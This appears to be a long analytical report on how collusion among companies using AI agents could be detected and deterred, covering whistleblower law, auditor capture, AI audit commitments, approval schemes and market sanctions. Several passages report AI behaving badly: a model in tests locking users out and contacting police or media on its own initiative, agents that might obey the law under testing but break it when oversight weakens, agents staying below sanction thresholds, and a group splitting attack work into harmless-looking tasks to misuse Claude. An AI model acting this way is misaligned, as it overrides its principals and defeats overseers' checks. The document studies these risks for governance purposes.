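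An estimator at one of the pump suppliers would rely on the general rules on competition law. The AI rules matter more for the model vendor's staff, who may notice what a customer's agents are doing. SB 53 covers only a small part of that staff. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But it concerns catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A vendor's employee who discovered the €200,000 overcharge would have to rely on California's older protection for people who report lawbreaking to the government.

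The European directive is broader. Staff can report to an authority without telling their employer first, and if the employer then dismisses them, it has to prove that the report was not the reason. The American bill would protect employees of AI companies nationwide and stop employers from using contracts to waive this protection, but it remains a proposal.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or to speaking out.

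The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

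The public evidence doesn't show which side is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and a researcher with good intentions can mishandle them. Nobody has alleged a ring like the one in this report, but the dispute exposes a gap in the law that would matter if there were one. Outside evaluators such as METR are private organisations, and SB 53 doesn't list them among the recipients of protected disclosures. An employee who tells an evaluator about a danger may therefore have less protection than one who writes to the attorney general, even if the evaluator is better able to understand the problem.

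Employees elsewhere will draw conclusions from such cases without knowing the facts. A traceability scheme can reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance which outside parties staff may contact, what information staff may show them, and that the company may not punish staff for doing so. For instance, the hospital could require every bidding supplier to accept these terms.

### Should agents report their principals?

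If agents replace employees who might have reported the collusion, perhaps the agents should report it instead. An agent sees its instructions, has no career to lose and can't be bribed with a share of the profits. If an agent had an independent 2% chance of reporting each rigged tender, it would have a 64% chance of exposing the ring over a year of 50 tenders, the same chance as 50 employees.

Some models have already reported their users in tests. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 described invented scenarios in which the model discovered serious wrongdoing by its users. When it had the tools and instructions to act boldly, it sometimes locked users out of their systems and emailed the media or the police. Agrawal and colleagues found in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) that the rate of whistleblowing varied widely between model families. It rose substantially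 when the instructions encouraged the agent to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex or came with a detailed procedure.

These findings weaken the case for relying on such reports, because the principal chooses the model and writes the instructions. A ring can rehearse a rigged tender with several models and deploy one that stays silent. The agents' probabilities of reporting are also not independent. Fifty copies of one model are likely to judge the same instruction in the same way, so if one misses a problem, the others probably will too.

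An agent may also know too little to report. Unless someone mentions the agreement to B's agent, the agent has less reason to be suspicious than an estimator who has heard the director joke about it.

As with screens, false alarms could easily outnumber correct reports. If 100 of a million tasks are part of a crime, and agents report 90% of these and 0.1% of the innocent ones, the police receive 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. Competitors could add to the false reports by planting forged evidence where a rival's agent will read it. Honest companies would respond by telling their agents less, which would make the agents less useful and their logs less informative.

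Such reporting also carries a political danger, because whoever trains the model decides what it reports and to whom. A government that wanted to suppress its opponents could use the same mechanism to make every agent an informer. For now, Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, published in January 2026, essentially rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation.

That seems right for reports that an agent makes on its own initiative. A narrow disclosure duty that everyone knows about beforehand is easier to justify. Many public buyers already make bidders sign a certificate that they set their price independently. The hospital could also require each bidder's agent to submit the instructions it received about price, with attestation that nobody has altered the agent's software. B's agent would then disclose the floor of €1.25 million without accusing anyone, and the authority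 could ask the sales manager where the figure came from.

This would still miss an instruction that B's director calculated by hand and disguised as a cost estimate. It also works only if the recipient reads the disclosure and acts on it. If the recipient is an auditor whom the suppliers choose and pay, an honest agent may pose little threat to the ring.

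## Choosing and paying auditors

An auditor with access to the suppliers' own records, including the instructions to their agents, could find much of what D's log lacks, so the suppliers would want one that favors them. Audit capture occurs when an auditor serves the interests of those it audits. It doesn't require a bribe, because an auditor may know that it will lose the next contract if its report is unfavorable.

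### What silence is worth

The economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of a captured overseer in 1986. His earlier working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), explains it with a factory. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner can't tell which, so an engineer tests a sample and reports the number of faults. If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, the owner can get an honest report at no extra cost by paying the engineer the same fee whatever the result. The engineer then has no reason to lie.

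Secret payments change this, because the worker earns more if the engineer reports few faults and can share the gain with the engineer. In Tirole's most extreme case, the owner then learns nothing and would do better not to hire an engineer. The owner does better if evidence about the true quality emerges later, because the engineer's pay can then depend on it.

An auditor who has found the truth therefore needs a reward for reporting it that is at least as large as the bribe for hiding it. Let *B* be what a true report would cost the audited company, and *k* the value to the auditor of each euro the company spends on a bribe. Secrecy is costly, so *k* is usually below 1. If *R* is the reward for a true report, the auditor stays honest if

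*R* ≥ *kB*

Now suppose that with probability *q* someone repeats the audit and exposes a false report, which costs the auditor *S*, for example through the loss of its licence. The company will pay only for silence that lasts, so the condition becomes

*R* + *qS* ≥ *k*(1 − *q*)*B*

Suppose an auditor finds proof of the agreement in A's records. The truth would cost A €5 million, each euro of bribe is worth 60 cents to the auditor, and an exposed auditor loses €5 million. But the same proof would also expose B and C, who have as much to lose as A and can contribute to the bribe. The reward needed to keep the auditor honest is then:

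| Chance of a re-check | A pays alone | A, B and C pay together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | €3 million | €9 million |
| 20% | €1.4 million | €6.2 million |
| 40% | None | €3.4 million |

Re-checking 38% of audits is enough against A alone without any reward, but stopping the whole ring takes about 64%. A designer who sets the rate with a single cheat in mind will therefore set it too low for a ring.

Large rewards for finding guilt aren't a good substitute. Like rewards for insiders, they may attract false accusations, and an auditor could also threaten an honest company with a bad report. More re-checks and heavier losses for false reports are less likely to cause these problems.

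Tirole expects most hidden rewards to take forms other than cash, and an auditor's client can offer several. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both incomes at risk. Even an ordinary audit contract can serve as a bribe. If it yields a profit of €50,000 a year and would otherwise last ten years, losing it costs the auditor about €300,000 at a discount rate of 10%.

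The audited party may also pay the auditor in advance not to investigate. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover this arrangement. It is harder to prove than a false report because the auditor never learns the facts it would have had to hide.

Tirole also argues that long relationships help such coalitions, because favours that nobody can write into a contract are easier to return over time. This supports replacing auditors regularly, though the evidence from India suggests that rotation alone doesn't achieve much.

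### The experiment in Gujarat

From 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential for pollution had to file an environmental audit every year. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and smoke, and report to the factory and the state regulator. On paper, an audit firm could lose its certificate for a false report, and it could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

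Factories, auditors and the regulator agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out, so auditors were probably making up some of the readings.

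Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants that were subject to these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly placed 233 of them in a treatment group. The other 240 continued as before. For the treatment plants, four things changed over the two years of the experiment:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
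2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The auditors knew this could happen.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

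The last change avoids the danger of rewarding guilty findings, because it pays auditors for matching a second measurement and not for catching polluters.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the ordinary plants. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many were just below it, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading. In the treatment group, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of 80%.

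Nine audit firms worked for plants in both groups at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The result holds when comparing readings by the same firm. Firms therefore reported differently depending on who had hired them, and the treatment didn't succeed merely by attracting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell at plants in the treatment group. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower, where a standard deviation measures how much plants normally differ. The dirtiest plants improved most. They also had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

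The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still attracts business, even with re-checks. If nobody re-checks, a plant can bribe an auditor it didn't choose. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor will still skip the work.

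About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and nobody knows whether auditors would have found new ways to cheat after the two years. The results are still the best evidence available on this question, because they show how changing auditors' incentives affected the harm the audits were meant to reduce.

The faulty pump component is the closest parallel, because a second laboratory can test pumps from the same batch, just as the colleges measured the same chimney. Price-fixing is harder to check, because two honest auditors may both search A's log and find nothing.

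### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, audited the German payments company Wirecard for about ten years and approved its accounts for every year up to 2018. Wirecard reported large profits from card payments that partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines supposedly processed on its behalf. A trustee supposedly managed the money in accounts at a bank in Singapore and later at two banks in the Philippines. EY had plenty of documents, including contracts with the partners, statements of the commissions they owed and letters confirming the balances, but for years it didn't test the most important fact, whether the money was in those accounts.

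In June 2020 the Financial Times reported that EY had gone more than three years without asking the Singapore bank directly how much it held for Wirecard. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. By then, the newspaper's earlier articles had pushed Wirecard to order a special audit from KPMG, another large accounting firm, which couldn't confirm that the partners' business was real. The two Philippine banks then said the documents about the accounts were false and Wirecard wasn't their customer. The missing €1.9 billion was about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet, and the company filed for insolvency within days. Its administrator later concluded that the partner business had never existed.

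A tamper-evident log would have preserved the trustee's letters but not shown whether they were true. The banks were the outside parties that knew the balance and had nothing to gain by lying. An auditor who wants to know what A told its agent should likewise get the log from the model vendor, not from A.

In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies, banks and similar clients. It also fined five auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. For a firm of EY's size, the ban and the damage to its reputation were far more serious than the fine. But the sanction came almost three years after Wirecard's collapse, and nobody had re-checked the bank balances while doing so could still have limited the losses.

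### Audits that governments order

A government can choose and pay the auditors itself. The economist Benjamin Olken tested how much this achieves in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Some randomly chosen villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug into the finished roads to estimate the actual cost of materials and labour.

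In villages with the normal chance of an audit, about 28% of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain lowered that share by about eight percentage points. Most of the theft continued, probably because auditors mainly found faults in the paperwork, which seldom led to punishment. Some of the corruption also changed form, as more relatives of the project's leaders got paid jobs on the road.

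Brazil's federal government chose which municipalities to audit by public lottery, and published the findings. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities that had already been audited with those facing their first audit. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8%, which is a relative fall and so smaller than the Indonesian effect of eight percentage points. It also raised the chance of later legal action by 20%, and the researchers attribute most of the fall in corruption to politicians' fear of such action.

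Both effects are real but modest, and they come from settings where one level of government audited another and the auditors' employer had no share in the stolen money. That condition does not always hold. In 2019, while journalists were exposing Wirecard, Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against the company's shares and filed a criminal complaint against reporters.

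The US government's own AI testers face questions about their independence. Staff of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department, report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An overseer who answers to the president's staff would be a weak safeguard if the ring included senior officials, though this arrangement doesn't show that anyone has influenced the testers' findings.

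### AI auditing at the end of 2026

So far, AI audits have mostly examined model developers, not companies like A that deploy agents. Audits of developers still matter for detecting rings, because developers often run the models and may hold the best record of a ring's instructions outside the ring. An audit could test whether a developer would notice several customers splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already used this tactic across multiple accounts, but that outside assessments often focus on single systems and miss it.

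Developers have a lot of influence over their assessors. Assessments are mostly voluntary, and the two sides negotiate confidential contracts that cover what the assessor may examine and publish. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an assessor that wants access to the next model may feel pressure to soften its conclusions. Financial auditors have similar conflicts of interest, but the law requires their audits and a regulator oversees them.

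Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it in some important way. They consider the top two levels unachievable for now and place the best current practice at the lowest. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and so would benefit from more auditing, but their low rating of current practice does not make their own work look good.

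On 29 September 2026, several companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

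In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

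This arrangement resembles the one that failed in Gujarat. The company hires the auditor, and the published commitments include no re-checks and no penalty for a false report. The auditor may also start work a month before the standards exist, and since these are internal standards, each company will presumably write its own. The board committee could help if its members are willing to dismiss managers, but they too owe their duties to the company.

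In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. If a company decides for itself when testing is appropriate, it can avoid testing when it has something to hide.

The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed a law that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the laboratories. An evaluator on the premises could see work that a company would leave out of a report. But daily contact creates the kind of long relationship that worries Tirole. American bank supervisors have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. After the financial crisis, a review led by the finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found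 its supervisors too deferential to those banks. Evaluators inside laboratories would need an outside employer, fixed terms and a waiting period before they could work for the company.

A legislature might improve matters while still letting the company choose its verifier. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, the largest developers would have to hire a verifier with a government licence. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so that the developer couldn't suppress it. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had warned of the weakness and the developer had ignored the warning.

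In the inequality, the threat of revocation raises *S*, the auditor's loss from a false report. For a separate yearly audit, the bill forbids payment that depends on the results. This rules out a crude bribe, but a developer could still hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

Publicly funded testers come closest to the Gujarat model. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose annual budget Brundage and colleagues put at £66 million, gets its money from the government and so doesn't depend on developers for income. But developers give it access to unreleased models voluntarily, so a developer may still be able to keep it from seeing the next one.

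### Why companies want to choose

Companies have respectable reasons for wanting to choose their own auditors.

One problem with assigning auditors at random is that few people have the necessary expertise. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessments of the most advanced AI. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by models, has about 15 to 20 staff. A random draw could give a company an assessor that doesn't understand its systems, though the draw can be limited to firms with the right skills. The shortage also means that an auditor may be a small organisation with little to lose, so its work would need more re-checks. If the auditor in the earlier example could lose only €1 million instead of €5 million, the rate of re-checks needed against A alone would rise from 38% to 75%.

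Secrecy is a stronger reason, because an auditor may see details that competitors or hackers would pay for, and every new auditor is another possible leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. This is a reason to keep a short list of carefully vetted auditors, but someone other than the company could still choose from it.

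Auditors also need to be appointed quickly, because developers change their systems often and an audit can be out of date within weeks. A company that has to wait for an official to appoint an auditor may delay a useful product or release it unaudited. The appointing body can avoid this by assigning auditors in advance for a fixed term, so that an auditor already knows the company when a new model is ready.

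OpenAI accepts part of the case against self-regulation in *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, which states that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide on the mechanisms of accountability. The Institute for Security and Technology's response, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), objects that third-party audits and other central requirements depend on earlier steps that the blueprint leaves out.

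The choice of auditor can determine whether a ring is exposed. Suppose one auditor in five would keep quiet about collusion in return for future business. If suppliers A, B and C choose their own auditors, each can look for one who would keep quiet. If an outsider draws an auditor for each supplier at random, the chance that all three would keep quiet is 0.2³, or 0.8%. An honest auditor may still miss the evidence. If each has a 30% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one of the three randomly drawn auditors finds and reports the collusion is about 56%.

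The money also has to come from somewhere else. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and industry levies as possible sources, but don't recommend one because there is too little evidence. They see promise in insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk. Insurance works better for accidents than for collusion, though, because liability policies usually exclude deliberate crimes, so A's insurer has little reason to look for a cartel. The hospitals have more reason to look for one. A levy of 0.5% on 50 pump contracts of €1.2 million each would raise €300,000 a year for auditors, compared with overcharges of €10 million.

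### A checklist

Because the Gujarat experiment changed who appointed, paid and re-checked the auditors all at once, nobody knows which of these powers a scheme could safely leave to the audited companies. For the pump suppliers, a cautious designer would settle five questions as follows:

1. Who appoints the auditor? The competition authority draws one at random for each supplier from a list of qualified firms. A supplier may object to a firm that works for a competitor, but may not name the replacement.
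2. Who pays? A fund that the suppliers don't control pays a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work. The auditor sells the suppliers no other services, or it could become another AC-Treuhand.
3. Who re-checks? A separate body repeats a random share of the audits without warning, and gets its evidence directly from the model vendor, the bank or a laboratory. It sets that share according to what the whole ring could pay for silence.
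4. Who may publish? The auditor sends its full report to the authority and the supplier at the same time. It may also say in public that a supplier refused access, or that the published version leaves out more than secrecy requires.
5. Who may dismiss the auditor? Only the authority, for reasons that it puts on record. The auditor's term otherwise ends on a date fixed in advance, and the supplier can't shorten it by withholding records or forbidding its staff to talk.

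## Checks that act before the harm

An audit or an insider's tip can expose the makers of the faulty pump component, but perhaps only after hospitals have used the pumps. Protecting the patients requires a gatekeeper who can stop the delivery. A gatekeeper is a party that can block an action because the action needs its consent or service. A company can stop its own agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that no participant in a shared market can stop everyone else's agents.

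### When punishment comes too late

Prevention matters most when the harm is irreversible, when it happens faster than anyone can read a log, or when it exceeds any penalty the ring could pay. But it also burdens every honest company that has to wait for permission. Checking every action is worthwhile if

*s* × *q* × *H* > *c*

where *s* is the share of actions that serve a ring's scheme, *q* the chance that the check stops such an action, *H* the harm that nobody can undo or recover later, and *c* the cost of one check, including the delay.

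Suppose one batch of pumps in 5,000 has a fault that its makers are hiding, and each such batch does €50 million of harm. A laboratory that catches 80% of these faults prevents an average of €8,000 of harm per batch, so a €2,000 test is worthwhile. Now suppose an official must approve every tender, also at a cost of €2,000. The official sees three valid bids and might stop one rigged tender in 20. Even if 5% of tenders are rigged and each rigged tender costs the hospital €200,000, the check saves an average of only €500 per tender. Screens and leniency are better value against ordinary price-fixing.

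### Approval by several parties

A common check requires several signatures. For instance, before a batch of pumps leaves the factory, the manufacturer's agent asks several approvers to sign the release, and the hospital's ordering system accepts the batch only if enough of them have signed. The hospital has to check the signatures itself, because a ring of colluding organizations could skip this step.

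Suppose a ring has a 10% chance of corrupting any one approver. If three independent approvers must all sign, the ring corrupts all three in 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of cases. If one owner controls all three, the ring only has to corrupt that owner, and the check fails in 10% of cases.

Requiring every signature causes delays when someone is away, so a scheme might ask for any three out of five. That rule fails completely once the ring holds three seats. At least one required signature should therefore come from an outside party, such as a laboratory that the hospitals pay. The table shows how often a harmful action would get through:

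| Rule | Five independent approvers | Ring already holds three seats |
|---|---|---|
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 100% |
| Three of five, including one named outside party | 0.5% | 10% |
| Three of five, including two named outside parties | 0.3% | 1% |

A required outside party makes the system less reliable. If each approver is unavailable on 5% of days, at least three of the five are available on 99.9% of days, but a required outsider holds up approvals on 5% of days. Letting either of two outside organisations sign cuts this to 0.25%, but a ring with three seats then needs to corrupt only one of them, which raises the risk from 10% to 19%.

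Independent approvers can still fail together if they rely on the same information. In the Bybit theft, several people had to approve the transfer, and they did because the hackers had tampered with the software that showed them what they were signing. The approvers of a pump batch should get the test results directly from the laboratory, and they shouldn't all use the same AI model to summarise the results.

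Human approval also works badly at high volume, since an official with 2,000 requests in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each. Tomašev and colleagues want people to check agents' payments, code and outside messages before these take effect, but warn that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking. It makes sense to reserve approval for rare and serious actions, and to add up related requests so that a ring can't avoid approval by splitting a large action into small ones.

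### Limits and delays

A spending limit caps the damage that agents can do before anyone reacts. If investigators take six hours to notice a problem, an agent that can pay out €50,000 a minute can move €18 million. A limit of €100,000 a day would reduce that to €100,000. A bank or marketplace has to enforce the limit, and should apply it to the agents' owner as a whole, because a company can create new agents at almost no cost. Even then, 20 colluding companies could move €2 million a day, so the bank also needs to look at where the money ends up.

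Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) suggest restricting the kinds of transactions agents can make and setting up procedures for freezing rogue agents' accounts. They warn that strict limits could drive agents to cryptocurrencies, which have irreversible payments and no built-in identity check. As one remedy, they propose training agents to refuse cryptocurrencies unless a human has authorised their use. That may restrain an agent acting on its own, but the humans in a colluding ring would give the authorisation.

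A delay gives outsiders time to object. Under EU procurement rules, a public buyer generally has to wait at least ten days between announcing the winner of a large contract and signing it, so that losing bidders can challenge the decision. In the rigged pump tender, the losing bidders are B and C, who will not challenge it. The delay would help only if someone outside the ring used it, for example if the competition authority screened the bids in that time.

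Tomašev and colleagues also propose circuit breakers, which automatically slow or stop a market. If the number of transactions jumps, or one group of agents starts to monopolise a resource, the market might raise fees or slow down the agents involved. In an emergency, it would pause all non-essential activity until someone had found the cause. This could stop a ring that trades a worthless security back and forth at high speed. But a ring could trade slowly enough to stay below the trigger, or set it off on purpose to interrupt a competitor's business. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of the monitoring from the agents to make this kind of gaming harder.

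Delays and limits can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. During an epidemic, a hospital may need 400 pumps overnight. An emergency procedure could allow the purchase at once and require a review afterwards. A colluding ring will try to use the same procedure, so the hospital should cap emergency purchases and have an outside party review each purchase.

### Refusal by providers and models

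A model provider or a cloud company that hosts agents can close a ring's account without waiting for a court. That stops every agent that depends on the account.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had closed the accounts of a group it linked to the Chinese state. The group had used the model Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It had split the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretended to be a legitimate security company.

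A ring can also spread its work across several providers. If A, B and C each use a different one, each provider sees only an ordinary supplier setting a price. Providers could pool what they know, but competitors who exchange customers' data and jointly refuse to serve someone may break privacy and competition law. Closing an honest company's account by mistake could also halt its business overnight. Unless the danger is severe, a provider should first suspend only the suspicious activity, explain why and offer a quick review.

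Developers can also train the model to refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should require this of agents in high-stakes settings such as government. Their agent would be loyal to its principal, but only within the bounds of the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". They argue that programmers don't first have to translate laws into code, as many legal scholars had assumed, because today's models can already reason about laws written in ordinary language with some reliability. They add that leading developers already instruct their agents to obey the law.

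A refusal by the model takes few resources and comes before the harm, but B's agent has no reason to refuse if nobody tells it about the agreement. A request to forge a test report should be easier for a model to recognise, but the manufacturers can get round this by giving it false measurements and asking for an ordinary report.

Training may also fail to make a model reliably law-abiding. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal side of the proposal workable but fears that agents could appear to obey the law during tests, then break it when oversight weakens.

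### Exclusion from a market

The operator of a market, or a large buyer, can refuse to deal with a ring's members. Idowu and colleagues describe three levels of exclusion for agents. An agent may lose access to valuable trades and face closer scrutiny, be suspended for a fixed period, or be banned permanently. Development banks already exclude companies. In 2022 the World Bank barred Colas Madagascar for two years over collusion and fraud in an airport project.

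A ban on an agent achieves little if its developer can change it slightly and register it as a new one. The ban should therefore apply to the company behind the agent, and preferably to its managers, who could otherwise start another company. After two Australian waste companies fixed prices, a court banned their former chief executives from managing corporations for five years.

Excluding a ring is hard when it makes up the whole market. If the hospital bans A, B and C, nobody is left to sell it pumps, and the suppliers know this. The hospital could ban only the ringleader, or find a fourth supplier before banning all three. A new competitor can also disrupt coordination directly. Idowu and colleagues cite research on the French mobile market, where three operators had held back low-cost offers until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012.

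Idowu and colleagues call their survey of anti-collusion measures mainly conceptual. It covers most of the checks in this section, but they haven't tested the full range on AI agents or examined rings that operate across borders. It is also unclear how the measures work together. Restricting messages between agents, for example, may make collusion harder but also prevent an agent from reporting it.

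### Automatic sanctions in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) tested automatic sanctions on agents in an experiment. Two agents each ran a firm in a simulated market for two products. In every round, each agent decided how much of each product to make, and higher total output lowered the price. The agents couldn't send each other messages, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits. They could collude by dividing the market, so that each firm concentrated on one product and faced little competition there.

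Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes:

- **Ungoverned.** The agents only had to maximise profit.
- **Constitutional.** Their instructions also contained a written ban on collusion.
- **Institutional.** A program watched the market data and punished signs of collusion under published rules. It started with a warning, moved on to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could finally suspend a firm from the market for several rounds. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits to reduce their fines. The program recorded every step in an append-only log.

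Each market received a collusion score from 0 to 4, based on a comparison with the outcome that economic theory predicts for competing firms. The score depended on how specialised the firms were and how far one firm dominated each product. Each regime had 90 runs, using six combinations of three models: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Regime | Average score | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
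|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | 3.1 | 71.1% | 50% |
| Constitutional | 3.0 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Institutional | 1.8 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

Sanctions lowered the score for all six combinations. The written ban had no reliable effect, and two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. This is a reason not to rely on instructions alone, although a model its developer has trained to refuse might behave differently.

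The program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings but only 12 suspensions, so the improvement probably came more from quick and likely fines than from exclusion. In runs with any sanction, the first took effect around the fifth round on average. A cartel that faces a 15% chance of discovery each year has much less reason to fear punishment.

The results may overstate the effect because the program looked for some of the same patterns that determined the score. An agent could have learned to avoid those patterns without competing much harder. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests a real change, but the fines may explain part of the drop.

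The experiment also tested agents whose owners were not colluding. Each agent pursued its own firm's profit, and an independent program with complete market data judged the results. By colluding, the owners of A, B and C could tell their agents to stay just below the published thresholds, or share the fines as a business expense. D could also switch off the sanctions if it joined the ring and ran the program.

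### How browsers enforce Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is a real-world system that combines a public log with a gatekeeper. When someone visits the hospital's website, the browser checks a certificate that links the site's cryptographic key to the hospital's web address. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate. If an authority gives a certificate for that address to a criminal, the criminal can impersonate the hospital.

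Authorities therefore submit the certificates they issue to public logs. A log returns a signed timestamp as a promise to include the certificate. According to DigiCert, a large certificate authority, Google began requiring logging for common types of certificate in April 2018, and browsers show a warning when a certificate isn't logged. Google's Chrome browser applies the rule only to authorities it trusts by default, so a company's internal certificates are exempt (DeBlasio, 2026, *Change to Chrome's CT policy*).

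This solves much of the completeness problem that affects other logs. A criminal can keep a false certificate out of the logs, but Chrome will then warn visitors about the site. If the certificate is in the logs, the hospital can find it and recognize that it didn't order it.

The best-known case began on 14 September 2015, when an authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. Google noticed it in the logs. Symantec called it a test and dismissed the employees involved, but a further search found more than 2,500 other improper test certificates. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an outside researcher, found more wrongly issued certificates in the logs. In March 2017 Google proposed withdrawing its trust in stages, and Symantec sold its certificate business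 to DigiCert later that year. Chrome stopped trusting the last of the old certificates in October 2018, three years after the first discovery.

Browsers can block individual certificates much faster. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) describes attacks on web addresses ending in .gh, .sl and .as, the national endings of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. Chrome immediately blocked the unauthorised certificates, then searched the logs for other affected organisations and blocked the unauthorised certificates it found there too.

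Chrome has also excluded several more authorities:

- **Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock.** Google announced on 30 May 2025 that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from these Taiwanese and Hungarian authorities from August. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) says that authorities must be worth more to users than the risk of trusting them. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* quotes Chrome's reason as "patterns of concerning behavior" over the previous year.
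- **Firmaprofesional.** On 10 July 2026 Chrome told this Spanish authority that it had broken a rule on keeping website certificates separate from other kinds. The cut-off for new certificates was 30 September. In its incident report, Firmaprofesional (2026) admits that it had confirmed it would follow the rule but never made a plan to meet the deadline.
- **eMudhra.** On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that this Indian authority had generated eight of its keys so badly that outsiders could work them out. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) reports that Chrome blocked the keys without users having to update or restart the browser. Chrome then removed one of eMudhra's two root certificates, on which its other certificates depend. It later announced a phase-out of the other because eMudhra had not shown that the problem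 ended with the eight keys, according to Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026).

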